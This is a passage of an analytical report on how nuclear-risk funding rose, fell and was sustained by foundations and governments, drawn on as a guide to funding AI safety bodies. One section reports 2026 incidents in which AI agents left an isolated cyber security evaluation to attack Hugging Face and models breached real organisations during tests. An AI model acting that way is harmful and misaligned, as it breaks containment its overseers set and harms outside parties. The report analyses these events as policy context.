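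MacArthur continued to fund research and writing on international security until 2005 but widened the programme to include sustainability, migration and refugees. The change affected Cornell's peace studies programme, which received MacArthur money for some of its work on ethnic conflict and then lost the foundation's general support. In 2002 MacArthur opened a narrower scheme to fund university posts for scientists who would work on security, provided that the universities kept the posts afterwards.

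Recipients shifted their priorities in the same way. In 1990 the Los Angeles chapter of Physicians for Social Responsibility co-sponsored an environmental symposium called "Healing the Planet", and one member in nearby Orange County said that the group was now "equally concerned" with slower kinds of global destruction. In Colwell and Bond's surveys, both larger and smaller groups ranked eliminating nuclear weapons among their top three goals in 1988, but neither did in 1992. Environmental goals became more prominent. *Frame Changes and Social Movement Contraction*, an analysis of the same two surveys, found that groups had moved from the nuclear freeze towards cooperation among many countries and global interdependence.

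Some of this broadening was a sincere response to a changed world, and some was a way of staying solvent. Either way, an organisation that widens its purpose can keep its staff and budget while the share devoted to nuclear work shrinks. AI safety programmes could likewise shift towards jobs, privacy or children's use of chatbots. Those are real problems, but a forecaster who counted only money for preventing severe harm would record a fall that a foundation's own accounts might never show.

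### When the danger came back

If donors left because the danger seemed to have passed, they might have been expected to return when it grew. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The United States left the INF treaty in 2019. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets the Doomsday Clock to show how close its experts think the world is to catastrophe. The clock stood at 17 minutes to midnight in 1991, two minutes in 2018 and 90 seconds in 2023. These settings are judgements, but few specialists would dispute that the danger has grown.

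The Hewlett Foundation had been giving as much as $5 million a year to nuclear work, but it stopped in 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea. Its president, Larry Kramer, told Callahan that Hewlett had always meant the work to be temporary and had chosen cyber security instead because it thought its money could do much more there. He didn't claim that nuclear danger had fallen. Hewlett was soon giving cyber security $10 million a year.

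Private funding then nearly doubled between 2016 and 2018, according to Manifold's figures, but the increase did not last. Those years included the North Korean missile crisis and President Trump's threats, so the increase fits the idea that donors respond to danger. Joan Rohlfing, who runs the Nuclear Threat Initiative, told Callahan that North Korea had brought in more small donors, and the Ploughshares Fund, a grantmaker, raised money for work on both North Korea and Iran. But small gifts can't explain an increase of nearly $40 million.

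The recorded peak also did little for the groups that try to raise the alarm. In June 2018 Kevin Martin, the president of Peace Action, told Callahan that most peace groups had "really been devastated in terms of funding". The Arms Control Association and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, two well-known Washington groups, each took in less than $1 million in 2016. Carnegie and MacArthur gave mostly for research and policy, while the grassroots groups relied on individual gifts and small family foundations.

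MacArthur made its last nuclear grants in 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine. When it announced that it would leave the field, Krepon noted that its assets had grown with the stock market, so it was not short of money. The 2025 consortium is small compared with the funding the field had lost, and Persbo and Seyle probably would not have written of a crisis that May if a larger recovery were under way.

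Private donors did not respond in proportion to the danger, and the people who gave Callahan reasons mostly talked about things other than the danger itself. Stephen Del Rosso, who directed Carnegie's work on security, said that many foundations don't know how to judge whether such grants have worked. John Tierney of the Council for a Livable World said that it was hard to raise money from younger donors, who had never practised hiding under a school desk. Meg Gage, who co-founded a fund for peace groups in the 1980s, doubted that grants could start a movement where none existed, or that a movement could start without grants.

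Ordinary people can also consider something dangerous without treating it as a priority. In 1986 the sociologist Howard Schuman and his colleagues studied why many Americans who thought a nuclear war might well kill them did not name it among the country's biggest problems. Some saw nuclear war as a distant prospect, while unemployment and prices were problems already. Others said they could do nothing about nuclear war. People who hold either view would have little reason to donate more because a treaty has expired.

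Elections and new presidents can bring some people back to nuclear activism, at least for a time. The Los Angeles Times' *Cold War Activism Heating Up Again* links a small revival in 2000 and 2001 to the change of president. Activists hoped that George W. Bush's call to abandon the treaty limiting missile defences would add to it. One organiser in Orange County, who had spent the 1990s campaigning for the homeless and against a harsh sentencing law, called a meeting in September 2000, after the party conventions. He expected about a dozen people, and 80 came. A new national group, Back from the Brink, signed up more than 16,000 members and raised more than $300,000. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which two men started in 2001, had more than a hundred times as much money.

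Changes in perceived danger therefore explain why donors leave the field better than why they enter it. A board may end a programme either because the danger seems lower or because its grants seem to do little. To start one, it has to believe both that the danger is high and that its grants would reduce it, and since 2014 donors have mostly doubted that their grants would.

### News that could reassure AI donors

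The news about AI in 2026 has mostly been alarming. In July some 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) took part in a cyber security evaluation that should have kept them isolated. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the evaluation group METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

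On 29 September, within eleven weeks of the Hugging Face attack, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies responded with a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). By Meyer's argument, even a weak agreement can calm people if somebody appears to be in charge. But the accord has nothing comparable to the INF treaty's inspections and destruction of missiles, and one more serious break-in could discredit it.

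The United States and China have also agreed to hold talks on advanced AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The START I talks took nine years, and the freeze movement faded during them. Talks on AI could lower concern in the same way, long before they led to any limits on the technology.

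A claim to have solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, would resemble the Soviet collapse more than a treaty, because it would seem to remove the source of the danger. The claim would probably come from a company with products to sell, and most donors could not quickly check it. Good grantmakers would fund independent tests. Others might stop funding AI safety, especially if they already wanted to.

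A long plateau in AI progress would instead make the people who raised the alarm look foolish. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that by 2030 developers could train a model with roughly 10,000 times the computation of GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, but that anything much larger would run into limits on electricity and chips. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has made a similar point about cost. The largest training run cost about $5 million in 2020, and spending rose roughly 300-fold over the next five years. Another 300-fold rise would bring the cost to $500 billion in 2030, which companies could not afford.

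If progress stalled at that point, critics would cite every missed prediction as proof of a panic, and campaigners would find it harder to win new laws. A plateau would also have no date on which donors could reassess their giving. There was no sign of a plateau by September 2026, when Epoch AI reported that the best score on its index of AI capabilities had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years.

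AI safety depends less on mass membership than the peace movement did, and more on a small number of donors who follow the subject closely and would read an accord before deciding that the danger had passed. The nuclear record suggests that such knowledge offers less protection than it seems to. Hewlett and MacArthur employed specialists and knew that the weapons still existed, but both left the field because they thought their money would do more elsewhere. AI donors could reach the same conclusion even while the danger was rising.

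### How long the money is needed

Whether a fall in funding would be a mistake depends on how long the danger lasts. Nuclear war is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a state risk, a danger that lasts as long as a certain condition does, in this case the existence of the weapons. If the chance of a nuclear war is 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 percent. A programme of grants and diplomacy that halved the yearly chance would lower this to about 22 percent if it ran for all 50 years. If it stopped after ten years and the yearly chance returned to 1 percent, the total would be about 36 percent. The ten-year programme would therefore reduce the risk by only 3 percentage points, compared with 17 for the full programme.

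Other dangers exist only during a transition. Suppose that building the first AI systems far more capable than people carries a one-time 10 percent chance of disaster, and that safety research can halve it. All of that 5-point reduction comes from work done before the systems are built, so it would make sense to cut funding sharply once the danger was over. On this view, donors should spend quickly now and expect their field to disappear.

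The philosophers Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung have argued that alignment may be a long and messy process, closer to curing all disease than to curing polio, though many people who work on AI safety think of it as a problem that can be solved once. A solution that works for one generation of models may also fail for the next. If every new generation carries its own small chance of disaster, the danger continues for as long as companies keep building more capable systems, and the total risk adds up as a small yearly risk of nuclear war does over 50 years.

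The risk would look low in any one year and the profits would be immediate, so there would always be a case for carrying on. Governments have kept their nuclear weapons for similar reasons, which leaves most of the risk to later generations.

Most of these reassuring milestones would not end the need for funding. An accord or a dialogue manages a continuing danger, and it works only while someone pays people to check that the parties comply. If AI progress plateaued, today's systems would stay in use, including agents that can break into other companies' computers, and they could do harm for longer. Only a proven solution to alignment could end the need for funding, and only if the danger was confined to a transition period.

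Even without reassuring news, donors can make the mistake of treating a lasting danger as one that will end. MacArthur's last nuclear programme aimed to end the production of material for bombs, a goal that could in principle be completed, and MacArthur left when production continued. Krepon objected that problems of this size need permanent management, and that each year without a nuclear explosion is itself a result. A donor who treats AI as a transition may spend a whole fortune by 2035, assuming the matter will be settled by then, and have nothing left if the danger remains.

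## Government budgets and permanent bodies

Several government programmes for reducing nuclear risk have outlasted the foundations that argued for them. Congress created Cooperative Threat Reduction in 1991, when private donors were leaving the field, and the programme still had its own budget account in 2026. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons, has operated since 1957. But some other public bodies with similar purposes have closed.

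Public funding seems more likely to last if it is backed by law and has its own budget line, which makes any cut visible. It also helps if the program employs staff and contractors who have allies in the legislature. International bodies can also rely on assessed contributions, which members owe under an agreed formula. A task that recurs every year has no obvious end point.

### Laws, budget lines and people who would object

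A US government programme normally needs one law to authorise the work and another, passed each year, to fund it. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar got authorisation for a programme to help secure and destroy Soviet weapons by amending a bill that implemented a treaty on conventional forces in Europe. The amendment let the Defense Department spend up to $400 million of its 1992 budget on this work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2015). At that stage the programme had only permission to draw on money meant for other things, and the department could have made little use of that permission.

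The programme now has its own account, with funds that remain available until 2028 (Office of Management and Budget, 2026). Multi-year money suits work that depends on foreign governments, because funds left unspent during a dispute over site access do not expire at the end of the year.

The Department of Energy's Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation account pays for work such as converting research reactors away from highly enriched uranium. Congress authorises this work in its yearly defence act and funds it in its yearly energy and water bill (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than six decades, so anything in it passes along with military pay and shipbuilding, whereas a separate bill on nuclear smuggling would need its own majority.

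The account received $2.396 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), and the Trump administration requested 4.6 percent less for 2026, a small cut compared with others in the same budget. Congress's final figure for diplomacy and foreign aid, which include American dues to the IAEA, was 5.7 times the president's request and only 3.5 percent below the previous year's, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The president's request for those programmes was therefore a poor guide to what they would receive.

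Members of Congress have local reasons to protect nonproliferation work. The Department of Energy (2025) told Congress that the nonproliferation office relies on other parts of the department, including those for weapons, nuclear power, environmental clean-up and science. Much of the work goes to laboratories and plants in New Mexico, California, Tennessee and South Carolina, whose senators and representatives notice when it shrinks. Pete Domenici, a senator from New Mexico, joined Nunn and Lugar in sponsoring a second round of threat reduction legislation in 1996. The nonproliferation account also pays pensions for former contractors' staff, which are owed regardless of world events.

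Such allies will also defend a bad project. In 2007 the department began building a plant in South Carolina to turn surplus weapons plutonium into reactor fuel. The Obama administration tried to halt construction in 2014 because of the cost, but the state's congressional delegation kept it funded until the department cancelled the contract in 2018, after spending more than $5 billion. For several years the plant's funding made the nonproliferation budget look healthier than it was.

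### When the task runs out

Much of the original threat reduction work was harder to fund than recurring work because it was meant to end. Dismantling a submarine, for example, needs funding only once. The programme survived by taking on new tasks. Its sponsors first presented it as an emergency response to the Soviet collapse, then in the mid-1990s as a way to keep weapons from spreading, and after the 11 September 2001 attacks as a defence against terrorism.

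Expanding the programme to other countries took longer. In 2002 the Senate agreed to let the Pentagon spend $50 million outside the former Soviet Union, but the House objected and Congress dropped the provision. Congress allowed such spending the next year, for short-term projects only, and the administration first used the authority in 2004 to destroy chemical weapons in Albania. By 2013 the Pentagon was spending roughly as much outside the former Soviet states as inside them. The programme continued after both its sponsors had left Congress, Nunn in 1997 and Lugar after losing his seat in 2012.

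Total US spending on threat reduction across all departments fell 24 percent in two years, from about $1.65 billion in fiscal year 2013 to $1.25 billion in 2015. The Congressional Research Service gives the 2016 request as $1.4 billion on one page and nearly $1.67 billion on another, so it is unclear how much of the loss the administration wanted to restore. The programme's content had changed more than its total. Work on biological threats made up nearly 60 percent of the Pentagon's 2016 request, so counting the whole request as nuclear risk funding would give more than twice the true figure.

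The IAEA's work is ongoing because reactors keep producing material that inspectors must account for. Its members also pay assessed contributions. The United States owes about a quarter of the agency's regular budget, which was around €400 million a year in the early 2020s. A member that falls two years behind loses its vote. Finance ministries therefore treat the payment as a debt rather than a voluntary gift that must be justified each year.

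Dues protect a budget from falling, but they make it hard to raise because every member pays part of any increase. From the mid-1980s until 2003, the agency's main contributors held its regular budget to roughly zero growth after inflation, while the amount of material under inspection increased. After 2001, the agency expanded its work on protecting nuclear material from theft, mostly with voluntary contributions. These can arrive faster than dues, but donors can also withdraw them faster.

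Contributions assessed by a formula have kept the organisation that verifies the nuclear test ban funded, even though the treaty has never come into force. Countries that had signed the treaty created a preparatory commission in 1996 to build a worldwide network of stations that detect explosions, and signatories still pay about $130 million a year in total. The network recorded all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017, and it gained new users when it began sharing data with tsunami warning centres. A large member can still refuse part of its bill, as the United States did in 2001 when it decided to stop paying for the work that prepares for on-site inspections.

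### The two million dollars

Private money helped to start at least one of these programmes, Cooperative Threat Reduction. Carnegie Corporation, the Ploughshares Fund, Benedict's own foundation and other donors gave $2 million to support researchers at the Brookings Institution, Harvard, Stanford and Princeton. Benedict compared this sum with the nearly $8 billion spent on the programme, which by her account had secured about a fifth of Russia's warheads and nuclear material by 2004.

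The timing supports part of this. Ashton Carter, later secretary of defence, and colleagues at Harvard published a study of the Soviet arsenal in November 1991, the same month that Nunn and Lugar were gathering votes. The study came from a centre that Ford had helped to found with $3 million in 1973, and foundations had paid for eighteen years of expertise before anyone knew how it would be used. If the centre made the study possible, the cost must include Ford's grant, which alone was larger than the $2 million.

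Running the programme would have cost the foundations about $670 million a year over its first twelve years, more than ten times their total giving to the field. They could afford to develop a plan and show it to senators who had a bill to attach it to. Once Congress passed the law, the work no longer depended on the continued interest of MacArthur's board. But Benedict still called the programme "chronically underfunded" after thirteen years, which suggests that moving a cause onto the public budget makes its funding steadier but not sufficient.

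### Public bodies that closed

Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency by statute in 1961, with its own director, staff and budget. The agency negotiated treaties and argued for arms control within a government that spent far more on weapons. Its work was recurring, but it had no factories or laboratories and few voters who would miss it. Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, wanted to abolish it, and the Clinton administration agreed to merge it into the State Department. Congress passed the necessary law in 1998, and the merger took effect in April 1999.

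Most of the agency's functions continued in new State Department bureaus, so the merger barely shows in spending totals. But the agency's director had been able to take a view to the president that the secretary of state did not share, whereas an official inside the department has to persuade the secretary first. Supporters of the merger argued that arms control would gain from being closer to the centre of foreign policy. It probably did in some years, but its standing now depended on who was secretary.

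Cooperative Threat Reduction lost Russia, its largest partner, while its authorizing law and funding were still in place. A 1992 agreement gave American staff and contractors the legal protection they needed to work in Russia. The United States sent a draft extension in mid-2012, but by October Russian officials were signalling that they would let the agreement lapse. By then Russia could pay for much of the work itself, and it did not want American contractors inside sensitive military sites. The agreement expired in June 2013. A narrower arrangement kept civilian work going until late 2014, when Russia said it would no longer accept help in securing weapons-grade uranium and plutonium.

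Some members of Congress also turned against the work after Russia's attack on Ukraine. In 2014 the House passed a version of the defence bill that barred spending in Russia until Russian forces had left Ukrainian territory. The final law dropped that condition, but a bill for the next year prohibited new nonproliferation contracts with Russia unless the energy secretary granted a waiver. Threat reduction programmes also need the consent of whoever holds the weapons or materials, which Congress cannot secure by passing a law.

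In 2025 the Trump administration closed or gutted two bodies that had supported research on peace and security. One was the United States Institute of Peace, an independent nonprofit that Congress founded in 1984 and had funded ever since. The administration dismissed most of its staff at the end of March. A federal judge ruled in May that the takeover was unlawful, but an appeals court suspended her ruling a few weeks later, and by then the institute's work had largely stopped. The institute worked mainly on conflict resolution, so this was hardly a loss of nuclear risk funding, but it shows that a statute and a yearly appropriation may not protect such a body.

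The Minerva Research Initiative had less protection. The secretary of defence started it in 2008 to pay university social scientists for work relevant to national security, and it spent $15 million to $20 million in a typical year. In August 2024 the Pentagon announced $46.8 million in new grants, but within eight months it had ended the programme. Members of Congress rarely defend programmes that small, and the money had gone to professors scattered across universities, many of them early in their careers.

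These cases suggest that political allies protect a body better than a statute does. The arms control agency and the Institute of Peace were both established in law, but few members of Congress represented places that would lose from their closure. The nonproliferation account also has a law behind it, but cutting it would affect weapons laboratories in several states. Four or five cases are too few to prove this, and European governments may behave differently. Publicly supported peace research institutes in Oslo, Stockholm and Frankfurt continued after the Cold War, though they had nothing like Los Alamos to protect them.

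### The promise to Cornell

Foundations have tried to make their own support permanent. Ford foresaw that universities might lose interest in arms control, and in December 1978 it offered to help Cornell University fund its Peace Studies Program indefinitely. The chemist Franklin Long had founded the programme in 1970, and Ford had supported it since 1973. Ford gave $500,000 and Cornell added $250,000 to create a fund that was to support research and teaching for ten years and then serve as a permanent endowment.

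Ford also anticipated that Cornell might use the endowment as a reason to stop spending its own money. It therefore required the university to give the programme a further sum every year on top of the fund's income, starting at $30,000 in the first full year and rising after that. Ford's letter tied the increases to both inflation and the growth of Cornell's operating budget, so Cornell could dispute the amount but not its obligation to contribute. Cornell's president, Frank Rhodes, accepted, and wrote to Bundy at Ford that the university would also seek more endowment to keep the fund's yearly income from losing value.

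Cornell never paid the yearly sum. Its centre for international studies gave the programme some office space and administrative help, but both shrank over time. Judith Reppy, a scholar in the programme, came across the commitment a few years later. In October 1983 a Cornell vice-president, Robert Barker, drafted a memorandum warning that the university might be "delinquent". He also noted that it had not raised the additional endowment. Members of the programme kept raising the matter without success, including in a letter to a vice-provost in January 2016.

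The $30,000 was worth nearly $150,000 in 2025 dollars, a meaningful sum for a programme of that size. If Cornell had owed that much in real terms each year from 1988, when the first ten years ended, the unpaid total by 2025 would be about $5.5 million. The whole endowment was worth roughly $3.7 million in 2025 dollars when Ford and Cornell created it.

Nobody enforced the promise because everyone who could had stopped paying attention. Bundy left Ford in 1979, the foundation turned to other subjects, and the staff who had negotiated the grant moved on. Ford was not going to demand its money back for a field it was leaving. The people who did care worked for Cornell, so they could write memoranda to the university's officers but could hardly take it to court.

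The endowment money that Ford had already paid lasted, but Cornell's agreement to provide money later did not. The programme still exists, now as the Judith Reppy Institute for Peace and Conflict Studies, and still runs the weekly seminar that Ford's first grant helped to pay for.

Conditions of this kind sometimes work. MacArthur's 2002 scheme for university posts in security also relied on universities' promises to keep the posts afterwards. Many universities used the grants to cover positions they already had, which met the terms but added little. Cornell created a new post, with its provost's support. It kept this promise but ignored the other, perhaps because a professor with a permanent job is much harder to forget than a commitment in an old letter.

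### How the AI bodies compare

The UK AI Security Institute, set up in November 2023, is the best funded of the public bodies that test advanced models. It has no statute of its own. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers could merge or rename it without an act of Parliament.

It does have its own budget line. DSIT (2025), the department's published research plan, allots it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. Four years is a long commitment for a government, but the department calls its figures a guide. The budget is also flat, so at 2 percent inflation, £60 million in the last year would buy what £56.5 million buys in 2026/27.

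HM Treasury has since promised the institute an additional £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published that October. It did not say over what period. If the money covers the three years from 2027/28 to 2029/30, the institute's budget would rise to £100 million a year. In its submission before the Budget, the trade association techUK had asked for an increase, according to its *Budget Bytes* (2026). Technology firms are useful allies for the institute, but some may support it less after it publishes a damaging test of their products.

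The institute has new work with every new model, but it needs the companies' consent to do it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to demand a model, and Parliament would have to legislate to give it that power. They report that in September 2026 the White House asked leading AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days.

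The episode resembles Russia's exit from threat reduction, on a much smaller scale. In both cases the budget was in place, but those who controlled the dangerous material or technology, or a government with influence over them, cut off access. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, put AI safety at the centre of Britain's plans for leading the G20 in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that he asked companies to be transparent and to work with the institute, but he did not announce a duty to do so. Nunn and Lugar's programme survived their departure from the Senate because it was based in law, whereas the institute's support from Downing Street has no such protection against a change of prime minister.

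The American counterpart is weaker in nearly every respect. It is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until the administration renamed it. It receives about $10 million a year, around an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The nonproliferation account receives about 240 times as much as the American center.

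The centre started without a statute. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to put the centre into law and authorise funding. That would help, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

The centre's troubles in 2026 were more about control than budget. *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë*, an account of an Associated Press report by the Albanian outlet 24 Ore, reports that the government hired and removed a director within days in April, and that a successor resigned after a few months. The centre stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relaying an October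 story from The Information, describes a plan to move three senior officials there.

Some observers think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Supporters of the 1999 merger expected similar benefits for arms control. The risk is also similar, since a testing body that answers to a White House eager to win a race may find it hard to publish results that embarrass the administration. The centre's budget total would not show either effect.

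The European Union's AI Office has the firmest legal footing of the three. The European Commission created it by a decision in January 2024, and the EU's AI Act, which binds all member states, gives the Commission duties that the office carries out. This work grows as developers release new models. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess serious risks and report serious incidents, and the Commission can fine those that break the rules.

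The EU's AI Office is funded from the Commission's budget and EU programmes, which member states finance largely through payments fixed by formula. This is the closest equivalent in AI to the dues that countries pay to the IAEA. But the office is part of the Commission and has no separate claim on those payments, and the EU's current seven-year budget ends in 2027. The Commission could also keep the office's legal duties but assign fewer people to them.

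| Body | Legal basis | Money | Length of commitment | Tests it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | No statute of its own | £60 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | To March 2030; no period stated for the addition | Own budget line, recurring task, some allies |
| US centre | No founding statute; a House committee approved a bill in June 2026 | About $10 million a year | One year at a time | Recurring task |
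| EU AI Office | Commission decision and the AI Act | A share of Commission and EU programme money | Current EU budget ends in 2027 | Statute, recurring task, and formula payments indirectly |
| Illinois and California laws | State statutes | Companies bear the cost of compliance | Until a legislature repeals them or Congress overrides them | Statute, recurring task |

State laws avoid the budget problem by making AI companies pay. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. As enacted, the act does not require companies to hire an auditor, so a developer could comply by disclosing that it uses outsiders very little. Illinois law does require large developers to have outside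 audits.

A legal duty to buy audits can support a profession for generations. American law has required companies that sell shares to the public to publish audited accounts since the 1930s, and accounting firms have never needed foundation grants or government appropriations to do that work. AI audits would give evaluators a similar income, but only for checking what companies already do, not for researching new ways to make models safe or arguing that a company should not build a model at all. Congress could also end the duty in both states by passing a federal law that overrides theirs.

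Auditors who depend on a client's fees may be reluctant to fail the client. When the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor had been earning more from consulting for the company than from auditing it. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to inspect auditors, funded by compulsory fees on listed companies and brokers so that its budget would not depend on a yearly appropriation.

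## What happens when a dominant funder leaves

A foundation's board can close a programme at a single meeting, even if it still believes the danger is there. That decision can shrink a whole field if the foundation is a dominant funder, meaning one that provides so much of the field's money that other donors cannot quickly replace it. This has happened to nuclear risk funding at least twice, when the W. Alton Jones Foundation dissolved itself and when MacArthur ended its nuclear programme. Hewlett, a smaller donor, left between the two. None of the three said that nuclear weapons had become less dangerous.

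### Three departures

The W. Alton Jones Foundation, which supported environmental causes and work against the spread of nuclear weapons, had supplied a quarter or more of the nuclear field's money. Benedict dated its departure to 2000, but *Lost foundation*, in The Hook, a newspaper in Charlottesville, Virginia, where the foundation had its offices, places the announcement in September. The year must be 2001, judging by the other events the article mentions. The foundation may have cut its nuclear grants before the announcement.

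Employees learned of the decision on the day the press release went out. The family split the endowment of about $400 million among three new foundations run by the founder's descendants, and would not say why. Former staff had signed confidentiality clauses to get their severance pay, but a few talked to The Hook anonymously. One thought the siblings wanted to fund different things, and another thought the family felt its staff of more than 20 had too much control. One of the new foundations reportedly planned to work on housing for the rural poor. A former employee said the old foundation's grants had been "becoming effective".

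The Winston Foundation for World Peace, by contrast, phased out its work over seven years after its board decided to give away all its assets, and closed in August 1999, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Winston Foundation to Close After 14 Years* (1999). It had given nearly $15 million in total to international security projects, so the field lost far less funding when it closed. The long phase-out also gave its grantees time to prepare.

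Hewlett opened its nuclear programme in 2008, soon after four American statesmen, including Sam Nunn, had called for a world without nuclear weapons and shortly before Barack Obama became president. By 2014 the foundation had made 128 grants worth $24.7 million, or about $3.5 million a year, according to ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation’s Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015), an evaluation Hewlett commissioned from the consultancy. Hewlett set no end date at the start, and many of its partners did not know the programme was temporary. Other funders told the evaluators they felt "blindsided" after years of sharing their plans with Hewlett.

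MacArthur put a time limit on its programme in 2015, when it narrowed its giving to a few "Big Bets", each with an ambitious goal. The nuclear goal was for countries to stop making the uranium and plutonium that can fuel weapons and to eliminate their stocks, under an agreement negotiated by 2030. MacArthur spent $100.8 million on this between October 2014 and June 2020, through 228 grants to 88 organisations. At the end of 2020 it decided to end all its nuclear grantmaking after a final phase of about $30 million. Kalionzes and Schlater, who ran the programme, wrote that the foundation would send the last payments at the end of 2023. The last projects ended in mid-2024, so grantees had about three years' warning.

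### What MacArthur's evaluators found

MacArthur based its decision partly on an evaluation by ORS Impact, the same consultancy that had reviewed Hewlett's programme. The evaluators collected evidence from May 2019 to June 2020. They interviewed and surveyed grantees and outside experts, read grant reports, analysed how members of Congress talked about nuclear issues, and used a scorecard of legislation.

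They had to assess whether progress so far offered a "line of sight" to the programme's goals, which were a more stable system of nuclear treaties and norms by 2025 and the agreement on weapons material by 2030. They also had to assess whether the programme's theory of change, its account of how grants would lead to those goals, was sound, and whether world events still left openings for progress.

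The early steps of the theory had worked as expected. Grantees had produced credible proposals, delivered them to senior congressional staff, and kept unofficial talks going between countries whose governments were barely speaking. The evaluators linked their work to several national decisions, including the closure of the South Carolina plutonium plant that the state's congressional delegation had fought to keep. Grantees had also contributed to a decision to fund research on whether US Navy submarines could run on uranium unsuitable for bombs.

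The evaluators concluded that there was "not a clear line of sight" from gains like these to the programme's intermediate and long-term goals in the time allowed. The United States had pulled out of the INF treaty, the Iran nuclear deal and a treaty allowing observation flights, and the treaty system was "considerably weaker" in 2020 than in 2015. The evaluators wrote that limited progress might reflect a hostile political environment, inadequate data or gaps in the theory, but they did not settle which. The cause matters because a board might reasonably wait out a bad period in world politics but would need to redesign a faulty plan.

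The MacArthur Foundation warned that using the evaluation to judge the wider nuclear field or its grantees' general work would be "a misuse of this report". The evaluators tested one plan with fixed dates. They also listed opportunities for further work, such as supporting the Non-Proliferation Treaty and planning for the risks of new reactor designs.

MacArthur nevertheless left the whole field. Valerie Chang, who headed the programme, told Inside Philanthropy (*How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*) that neither the grants nor outside conditions offered a clear path to the goal. All the Big Bets had time limits, and MacArthur wound down the others too, but it ended the nuclear one earlier than planned.

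In reply, the Arms Control Association asked in *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* why MacArthur's board had not changed its goal and moved the money to nuclear work that was getting results. The association received $400,000 a year from MacArthur, a quarter of its budget, so it was not neutral. The question is still a good one, because missing a target for bomb material is not a reason to stop funding other work, such as talks between American and Russian experts.

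Some people in the field believe MacArthur's real reasons for leaving were internal. It had a new president, who was reviewing its priorities. Its lead nuclear grantmaker had left for another foundation, and by mid-2020 nobody senior remained to argue for the programme. If they are right, the evaluation served more to justify the board's decision than to prompt it. MacArthur has not confirmed this account, and outsiders can't check it.

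Others thought MacArthur was right to leave, because it had spent heavily for years with too little to show for it and the shock might make room for new people and ideas. The exit alarmed Toma, but she partly agreed. She wrote that funders sometimes keep a favourite organisation on "philanthropic life-support", giving it enough money to survive but too little to do well, and that some groups might now do best to merge or close.

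### Why prevention is hard to measure

In Carnegie Council's *Foundations Are Free to Innovate* (2010), a former grantmaker at Carnegie Corporation recalled that in the early 1990s his programme was called "Avoiding Nuclear War". No nuclear war happened, but that is very weak evidence that the grants helped.

Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent a year, and a programme either halves it or does nothing. The chance of five years without a war is 95.1 percent (0.99^5) if the programme does nothing and 97.5 percent (0.995^5) if it works. A board that began by thinking the two equally likely should, after five years without a war, put the chance that the programme works at 97.5 / (97.5 + 95.1), or 50.6 percent. The board has learned almost nothing about whether the programme works, even though halving the risk of nuclear war would be among the most valuable achievements in the history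 of philanthropy.

Boards therefore look for earlier signs of progress, such as a treaty or a change in policy. Hewlett set more than 100 policy targets in seven years. Its programme officers judged that over 80 percent of grants had met their targets, but ORS Impact questioned how candid the grantees' reports were, because a grantee that admitted failure could lose its next grant. MacArthur chose a goal that no grantee could reach unless several governments cooperated. Grantees could easily claim to have met Hewlett's targets, and MacArthur's goal was nearly impossible to meet, so neither was a good measure of the quality of their work.

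Fixed targets can also hide progress. Grantees at first told Hewlett's evaluators that their work on US-China relations had stalled. When the evaluators pressed them, they described progress towards a common language for discussing nuclear security, which nobody had listed as a target. Hewlett also kept US ratification of the test ban treaty as a target after it was no longer politically feasible.

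Credit is hard to assign even for a clear success. The Senate approved the New START treaty in 2010 after a campaign that Hewlett's grants helped to organise. The evaluators thought the campaign had mattered, but wrote that Hewlett was unlikely to have been the sole cause. Toma points out that few politicians would admit to changing their minds on a treaty because of lobbying. The former Carnegie grantmaker said he and his colleagues could at most find "trace elements" of their work in policy.

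Big successes are also rare. If a field produces something on the scale of Cooperative Threat Reduction at random, once every 15 years on average, a given five-year period has about a 72 percent chance of containing no such success. A foundation that reviews its programmes every five years would usually see none, even if the long-run return were excellent.

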